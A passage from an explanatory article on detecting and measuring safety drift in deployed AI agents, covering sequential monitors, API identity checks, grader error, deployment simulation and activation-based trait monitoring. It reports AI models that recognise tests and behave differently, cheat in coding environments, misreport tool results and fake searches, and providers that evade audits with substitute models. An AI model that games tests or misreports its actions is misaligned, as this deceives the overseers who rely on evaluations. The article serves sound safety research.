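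The minimum detectable drift for self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Qwen with reasoning on gives the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little and a small shift is easier to detect. For the harmful requests, with 35 questions and no paraphrases, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

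The table gives the main results. The first three rows show changes in self-interest answers, in percentage points. The last row shows an internal reading for power-seeking, which is how far the model's activations have moved in a direction associated with that trait, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
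| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers had moved by 1.2 points, well within the noise. The equivalence bound was 2.9 points, so this was a good null result by ordinary standards. With reasoning off, the same weights had moved by 30 points. A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this shift, which would affect any deployment that switches reasoning off to save time or money. In a separate run, also at 75% harmful, letting the model reason for just 256 tokens (word fragments) reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

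Kaplan doesn't know why this happens. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than the answers it gives after reasoning. Reasoning may also make the model's original safety training affect its answers again. He found little sign that the model was reaching bad conclusions in its reasoning and then hiding them, since fewer than 2% of replies paired misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer.

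The internal reading rose with the harmful share even while the answers given after reasoning stayed the same, but it was a poor guide to harm. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet the model trained only on correct advice behaved no worse on self-interest. The reading could therefore be used to detect that a model had changed, but judging whether the change was for the worse required a comparison with a harmless fine-tune.

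Measuring drift from the correct-advice version isolates the effect of the harmful answers, which suits research into causes. An operator needs to measure the total change since release, because a deployed system's margin depends on it. With reasoning off, the correct-advice version of Qwen refused harmful requests 31 points less often than the unmodified model, and the Llama version refused them 19 points less often. Kaplan treats these findings as exploratory because he had not planned the comparisons, but an operator who measured drift only from the correct-advice version would miss both drops.

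Pooled scores can also hide drift. In an earlier run covering seven traits, the overall score fell by 2.6 points after fully harmful training, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

The study has one author, and most versions come from a single training run. AI models helped to write the code, the analyses and the drafts. Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drifts and the equivalence bounds only after the experiments, and readings from different servers varied by up to 3 points, about as much as the smallest drift he claims to detect. These limitations do not undermine the 30-point result, which is many times larger than the noise and resembles what happened in Llama. It is harder to say how far the findings extend, because Kaplan induced the drift himself in two small models and did not test provider updates, larger models or a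 model that conceals drift on purpose. The smallest drift he claims to detect is also far larger than the shop's limit of 0.02 percentage points. A question set like Kaplan's can warn the shop that the system's behaviour has changed, but the shop would still need a large sample of tasks to learn how much of its margin remains.

### Looking more than once

The shop would rather test every week, or after every task, than wait three months between tests. But a 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li reran a standard test on a rolling window every time a new score arrived, which he describes as the usual industry practice. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing ever changed.

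Anytime-valid tests solve this problem. They limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks and whenever they choose to stop. It helps to think of one as a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the system has become worse. If the system has not, no strategy can be expected to make money, so the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. For the shop, a simple version works like this:

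1. Before monitoring starts, choose a reference rate, here the 4 per 100,000 observed at release, and a worse rate to bet on, say 10 per 100,000. Set the stake to 1.
2. After each harmful action, multiply the stake by 10/4, or 2.5.
3. After each harmless task, multiply the stake by 0.99990/0.99996, which is very slightly less than 1.
4. If the stake ever reaches 20, raise an alarm. Otherwise continue with the next task.

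The alarm threshold is 1 divided by the acceptable false-alarm probability, so a probability of 5% gives a threshold of 20. If the true rate is no higher than the reference rate, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After the shop's 100,000 tasks and 9 harmful actions, the stake is about 9.5, so there is no alarm. If harmful actions continued at the same pace, the alarm would come roughly a month later. The shop can check the stake as often as it likes without raising the false-alarm probability above 5%.

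The guarantee depends on the reference rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI agents and requires a reference at least as high as the rate in normal operation. The shop only estimated its 4 per 100,000, and the true rate at release could have been as high as 7.2. With 7.2 as the reference and a bet on 12, the same 9 failures leave the stake at 0.8, slightly less than the gambler began with. The shop therefore has to choose between a faster alarm and a safer guarantee. With the published test, testers don't have to choose a single worse rate to bet on, because the test spreads the stake over a range of them. Its control of false alarms also doesn't require the tasks to be independent, which matters when one bad template can cause a run of failures.

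Another problem is that a long period of good behaviour would make the alarm slow to respond to new drift. At exactly 4 failures per 100,000 tasks, the gambler loses about nine-tenths of the remaining stake with every 100,000 tasks, so after a good year there would be almost nothing left to bet with. CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this by keeping a score that rises after each failure, falls a little after each success and never drops below zero, so past good behaviour cannot keep lowering it. Any CUSUM monitor will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Its users set the threshold to balance false alarms against delay, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to language-model agents and fits the monitor on healthy runs only, so it needs no labelled examples of failure.

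Some monitors compare full scores instead of counting failures. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one that sends each prompt to both the release model and the current one, and grades both answers from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network trained on earlier pairs places the bet. The researchers removed the safety training from three open models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the mildest alterations to Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Users can also set a tolerance so that small changes do not trigger an alarm, but this tolerance is a distance between two sets of scores and does not convert directly into a limit such as 20 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks.

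A test for any change also reacts to improvement. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a model that translated much better, their test flagged the difference in nearly every run after 100 samples. An operator who cares about the safety margin will usually prefer an alarm that responds only to failures. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes such an alarm for systems that look up documents before they answer. The alarm tracks only how often the system misses. When scores shifted without causing more misses, it went off in 0.3% of runs, compared with 96.9% for a detector of any change. The test by Richter and colleagues can also overlook a change confined to rare inputs. For example, ordinary prompts would probably never reveal a backdoor that only one phrase activates.

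### Checking which model is answering

A customer who reaches a model through a provider's interface may also want to know whether it is still the same model. Checks for this can be cheap enough to run every hour, such as the log-probability method of Chauvin and colleagues, which flagged the 37 suspected changes described earlier. Because even an unchanged model returns slightly different probabilities for identical requests, the researchers compare the average probabilities in two batches of answers, then shuffle the answers between the batches many times to see how large a difference arises by chance.

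In experiments, a method that checks a model's output probabilities could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT‑4.1, compared with $146 for the method from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares samples of full answers. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter returned output probabilities.

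*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without the model's output probabilities. The method sends random prompts three times each, with the model's randomness set to its minimum, and keeps the few that still produce different first words. For these prompts, two words are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model's weights can change which one it produces. If a prompt that used to give mixed answers starts to give the same answer every time, the model has probably changed. This costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only the text.

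These methods compare a model with its own past, so they cannot show whether it was originally the advertised model. A provider could also randomly send some requests to a cheaper substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as one way to evade an audit, along with recognising benchmark questions and answering those properly. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run the genuine model and compare. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by ranking each answer from the provider among many answers from the genuine model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

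Honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own randomness settings and add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. It measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the genuine model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. On 26 endpoints the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older methods caught nothing in the settings where the researchers tried them, but these were adapted versions tested by the developers of a competing method, so the comparison may be unfair.

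The substitute closely resembled the real model in the cases where *API-TAIL* failed. In one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected that the previous release of Qwen, served by its own developer, had answered 10% of requests in place of the current release, even with 400 requests. This is a problem for a customer who depends on safety results, because a previous release could write in much the same way and still refuse different requests.

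An identity check also doesn't measure how much margin a change has used up, so after an alarm it is sensible to rerun the frozen questions and take a fresh sample of tasks. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence when an agent has memory, because notes like those in *The Memory Trap* can change its behaviour while the model stays the same. The shop therefore has to run the frozen questions on the agent as customers use it, with its notes, tools and system prompt in place.

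## Behavioural testing: estimating the failure rate from samples

Calculating the safety factor requires a failure rate, which frozen questions don't give. To estimate it, testers draw tasks at random from everything customers asked over some period, and a grader marks each one as harmful or harmless.

The upper bound from the invented shop's release test, 7.2 per 100,000, accounts only for random sampling error. Grading mistakes, or a sample that differs from real use, can distort the result far more.

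### Grader errors

If the true rate of harmful actions is p, and the grader catches a share s of them but also wrongly flags a share f of harmless tasks, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When failures are rare, the false alarms in the second term far outnumber the real failures in the first. Even a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless task in a thousand would raise about 200 false alarms on the shop's 200,000 tasks, alongside the 8 real failures. The measured rate would then be 104 per 100,000, five times the limit. A person can correct this with fairly little work by checking the 208 flagged tasks.

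Misses are harder to find because nobody looks at the tasks the grader passed. Rechecking a few thousand of them at random would probably turn up nothing, even if the grader had missed several. Testers can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 45 out of 50, its true catch rate could be as low as 80%. Dividing the upper bound of 7.2 by 0.8 gives 9.0 per 100,000, which lowers the shop's safety factor from 2.8 to 2.2. The adjustment works only if the planted failures resemble real ones.

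AI graders also make systematic mistakes. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that AI graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. A grader may also pass harmful instructions because the answer includes a warning. An update that taught the shop's agent to add more warnings could then lower the measured failure rate without making the agent safer.

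The same paper recommends grading whole conversations, because a model may refuse at first and give way after several follow-up questions. Testers who do this need a limit stated per conversation. If each reply independently had a 4 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies would have about a 40 in 100,000 chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

### Unrepresentative prompts

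Suppose, again with invented figures, that refund requests are 10% of the agent's tasks and lead to 31 harmful actions per 100,000, while all other requests lead to 1 per 100,000. The overall rate is 4 per 100,000. A tester who draws half the sample from refund requests because they seem more interesting will measure 16 per 100,000.

The tester can correct this by weighting each group's rate by its share of real traffic. Deliberately oversampling refunds and then reweighting finds more failures for the same effort. But the correction works only for groups the tester has thought of, and the shares have to be current. If refunds grow to 20% of requests, the overall rate rises to 7 per 100,000 even if the agent doesn't change.

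### Deployment simulation

A model that nobody has released yet has no live traffic to sample. OpenAI's researchers get round this by borrowing the traffic of the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. Software removes identifying details first.
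2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and take the share of replies it flags as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment and sexual content to lying about the results of tools. They compared their forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

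The simulation was good at predicting whether the real rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. In the categories that both it and the difficult prompts covered, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Thirteen cases are not many, but the simulation was right in every case where the difficult prompts were, and in five more. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so they could not show a change. Over all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

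The simulation's forecasts of the actual rates were mostly within a factor of two to five. That is impressive for a forecast, but a safety factor of 2.8 can absorb a twofold error but not a fivefold one. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

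To find out where such errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate new replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the new replies and the originals had to come from the test set-up. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the new replies, which differed from the software serving ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. Small differences in settings matter in general. Kaplan, for example, found drift with reasoning switched off that was invisible with it on.

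The simulation came closer than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that were steadier. For example, GPT-5.2 lied about tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207, more than triple the old rate. Nobody knows beforehand which categories will change, so it seems sensible to look at both the old rate and the simulated one, and investigate when they disagree.

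The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not quite a pure test of prediction. The team registered one set before release, then improved the method and registered another after release but before looking at the real data. The first set did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant amount. The second did, and its advantage shrank but remained after the team corrected errors it found after seeing the results.

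The study also found that the failure rate for a typical category varied more within the life of a single model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings during each model's life, so the researchers cannot say how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the first two weeks after release may not describe the third month. The shop would do better to spread its sample over many weeks and record the date of each task.

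Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on outside systems. Replaying a refund request with the real payment tool would pay the customer twice. Williams and colleagues used another model to generate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The shop could build something similar from its order records.

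The method still works to some extent without OpenAI's conversations, which outsiders don't have. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when it used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations is useful partly because they don't look like tests. A model that can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently during one. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts produced by GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. The traditional tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and requests for a file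 called "solution.py".

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. But according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

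The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it notices a test, so testers overestimate the safety margin. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In a coding environment that tempts models to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

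OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their performance apparently depended on what they thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect a warning did so 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

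Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This may also explain the Fable result, because the added line described what the benchmark measured. The OpenAI comparison is limited too, because its test cases only approximately matched real cases.

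A test can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and OpenAI acknowledged both possibilities in a post in early December 2026. According to Infobae, OpenAI also wrote that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one may look artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a replayed conversation as a test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

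A system that behaves better when it suspects a test can appear safer than its baseline only because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks when it believes a task is real, and 2 when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the test tasks, testers will measure 6 per 100,000. If an update raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, they will measure 2.8. The failure rate appears to have fallen by more than half, but customers still face 10. The best protection is to count failures in live traffic, where there is no test to recognise, and to be suspicious of improvements that appear only in staged tests.

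### The rule of three

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. The observed rate is then zero, but the upper bound is not. If the true failure rate is p and tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the number of clean tasks needed to show that a system meets it. The last column of the table assumes that the shop handles 400,000 tasks a year and grades them all.

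| Limit | Clean tasks needed | Time at the shop's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per 100,000 | 15,000 | 2 weeks |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 9 months |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 7.5 years |
| 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 75 years |

These are minimums. An agent with a true rate of 4 per 100,000 is well below the shop's limit of 20, yet it has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 15,000 tasks. With one failure, the shop would need about 23,700 tasks to support the same conclusion. It should choose a larger sample from the start, because testers who extend a test each time it fails will pass some agents they shouldn't.

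### Rates too low to test

Aviation engineers have already faced the problem shown in the bottom rows of that table. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that software meets the standards society sets for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would average about 10 billion hours between failures, which is more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

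Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. They tried this with data from six programs, assuming that the trend would continue perfectly. For one program, developers would have to fix 23 bugs before the forecast rate was low enough, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but nobody can justify that assumption for such low rates without the testing it was meant to avoid.

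Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a long run without failures should lead us to expect. Starting from no prior knowledge, after a clean period of length t₀ the probability of a further clean period of length t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 15,000 clean tasks, there is an even chance that the next 15,000 will also be clean. To have even odds that the system will run for a billion hours without failure, testers would first need to watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those beliefs. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the system will probably last a million must have more or less believed it already.

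A good track record gives only limited assurance about the next release. If a developer's method has succeeded n times out of n, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four safe releases, the chance that the fifth will be safe is five in six, assuming it resembles the first four.

Butler and Finelli's argument about repairs applies even more directly to a system that drifts. A fix may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault could be. They argue that the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure from it. A model update raises the same problem. If the shop needs 300,000 clean tasks to show that it meets a limit and its provider updates the model every six months, it will never finish, because each update restarts the count. Butler and Finelli note in a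 footnote that all their calculations assume a constant failure rate, and that a changing one would need even more testing.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Thirty million test tasks would be expensive but not unreasonable. Butler and Finelli allow for faster testing in principle. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. But they note that checking whether an answer is correct can take much longer than producing it.

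Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing has made much more testing feasible. That leaves doubts about the test environment and about whatever decides if an output is right, which for an AI system are the simulated tools and the grader. In a test of 30 million tasks, a grader with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about 30,000 tasks for people to check. If it missed half of the harmful actions, the upper bound on the failure rate would double.

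They also point out that they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though other writers often cite them for one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford to collect. Where the evidence falls short, the honest options are to leave the system undeployed or to openly accept a less demanding requirement as a decision about acceptable risk.

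### Forecasting rare failures

A count of failures does not distinguish a prompt that could never cause harm from one that causes harm once in a thousand attempts but did not during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference between prompts to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

For each test prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many replies or, for a specific reply, by reading its probability directly from the model. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line,

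log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a deployment with n prompts, the worst should score roughly at the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and reversing the conversion gives the forecast probability for that prompt.

In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the single worst has 0.1%. On these invented figures, the fraction is three-quarters, and the line continues like this:

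| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. The line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that pattern here, and their plots often, but not always, look straight. If the tail follows another pattern, the forecast will become less accurate the further it extends beyond the data.

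To measure the error, they generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

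Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate, with errors of about six- or sevenfold, but an error of that size would still eliminate the shop's safety factor of 2.8. The forecasts are more useful for warning that a behaviour absent from the test will probably appear in use than for measuring the margin.

Drift can make the fit unreliable. The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails. They point out that attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and that people put models to new uses as capabilities grow. The system itself may also change. If an agent writes a note like those in *The Memory Trap*, a line fitted to its earlier scores cannot predict how it will behave afterwards.

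Testers can also look for rare failures where they are most likely. Williams and colleagues calculate that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest skewing the sample towards risky conversations and correcting for the skew afterwards, as the shop did with refunds, and they cite 2026 work on such methods by Angell and colleagues. This can greatly reduce the testing needed if testers know which conversations are risky, but it cannot find a failure that depends on a new tool or ability if none of the old conversations would trigger it.

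Jones and colleagues propose repeating their forecast during deployment, using the highest elicitation probabilities seen in live traffic. Regular refitting would make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in what people ask. But each new fit describes the system only as it was when the data were collected, and an update the next day could make the forecast wrong.

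## Inspection: examining the model's internals

When an update changes a model's weights, a tester who only samples outputs has to start counting failures again. Someone who has the weights can examine them before deploying the new version. Developers and businesses that run open models on their own servers can do this, but customers who only have access through a provider's interface cannot.

Testers can fairly easily show that a model's internals have changed. To estimate a safety margin, they also need to know what failure rate the change corresponds to, and whether that correspondence will still hold after the next update.

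### Finding a direction for a trait

At each layer, a language model represents every word fragment as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and traits such as honesty or sycophancy often correspond roughly to directions in that space.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, find directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they take four steps:

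1. Write five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model that it is a safe, responsible AI, and another that it has no safety constraints.
2. Combine every prompt with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 inputs on each side.
3. Record the activations at one chosen layer for the last word fragment of each input, just before the model starts to answer.
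4. Average the 150 lists on each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1.

In symbols, if h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, the direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

To choose the layer, the researchers push the activations along each candidate direction and look for a layer where this strongly changes the model's answers without making them incoherent.

They then measure drift with 115 neutral prompts that do not mention the traits. They average the activations over these prompts before and after fine-tuning, and multiply each average by d, number by number, adding up the products. The difference between the two sums is the drift along that trait:

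drift = h(after) · d − h(before) · d

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 4) with harmless system prompts and (2, 0) with harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction from harmful to harmless is (0.6, 0.8). If an update moves the average on neutral prompts from (4, 3) to (3, 2), its projection onto this direction falls from 4.8 to 3.4, a drift of −1.4 (away from harmlessness). Activations in one model can be about 80 times as large as in another, so Nghiem and colleagues divide the drift by the length of the neutral-prompt average before the update. That length is also 5 here, so the normalised drift is −0.28.

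In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a closely related tool for monitoring and controlling shifts in a model's character. Nghiem and colleagues built one for comparison, a single direction for "evil". They extracted it from the model's activations on a filtered set of its own answers, rather than from its activations just before it answers.

### From movement to a failure rate

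A drift of −0.28 has no obvious meaning for a customer. Testers need a calibration curve that links internal drift to a measured failure rate.

Nghiem and colleagues made one for each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model three times on each of four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture containing some harmful requests, and mathematics problems. At 13 points in each run, they recorded the seven drifts and measured the misalignment rate, which is the share of answers to a standard set of questions that GPT-4o judged clearly misaligned. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the drifts.

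To test the curves, the researchers fine-tuned the models on three new datasets. Risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice made the models misaligned, but number sequences did not. The researchers called a saved model state dangerous if its misalignment rate exceeded 6%, and 217 of the 468 states were dangerous by this definition. The table compares their monitor with simpler ones.

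| What the monitor measures | Dangerous states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The choice of traits matters, since seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous states. A single summary number also loses too much information. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but one had a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the other 29.2%. The fitting method makes a large difference too. The top row of the table shows the best of three fitting methods. With a linear fit, the same seven drifts missed 16.6% of dangerous states and flagged 21.1%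 of safe ones.

A further experiment tested whether the monitor responds specifically to harmful training or to any fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment rate was 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous states. The missed states all had true misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold for counting as dangerous.

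Even so, the invented shop could not estimate its margin from such a curve. Its limit is 20 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks, while 6% is 6,000 per 100,000. A monitor that reliably distinguishes 4% from 8% may be useless for distinguishing 4 per 100,000 from 40. To draw a curve for rates near the shop's limit, testers would have to measure very low failure rates in many altered copies of the agent. If they used 48 training runs, as Nghiem and colleagues did for calibration, and tested each resulting copy on 200,000 tasks, they would need 9.6 million tasks.

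Afterwards, each check would take only 115 prompts, which could make the initial work worthwhile for a developer that updates its model often. The operator would still need to allow for errors in the curve. If earlier predictions had been as little as half the true rate, a prediction of 8 per 100,000 would mean an upper bound of 16 per 100,000 and a safety factor of 1.25. The curve would also apply to only one configuration. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, internal readings rose with the harmful share of the training data while answers given after reasoning hardly changed, so the same reading can correspond to very different failure rates with and without reasoning.

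### Comparing weights

A tester who has both versions of a model can also subtract the old weights from the new. If every difference is zero, the weights have not changed, and no statistics are necessary. Otherwise, the simplest measure is the size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

As the table shows, the overall size of the weight change is a poor guide to harm. Training on arithmetic can change the weights a great deal without making a model dangerous. Measuring the change in each layer separately works better, probably because it preserves some information about where the change happened. Testers could also compare the pattern of the change with that of a known harmful fine-tune. Kaplan cites preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger that changed weights can reveal misalignment directly.

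Weight comparison cannot detect drift that comes from an agent's live state, such as the notes in *The Memory Trap*. Activations depend on what the model is reading, so a tester who included the notes in the prompts might see their effect. Nghiem and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so their curves may not be accurate for drift caused by memory.

### Whether the curve survives the next update

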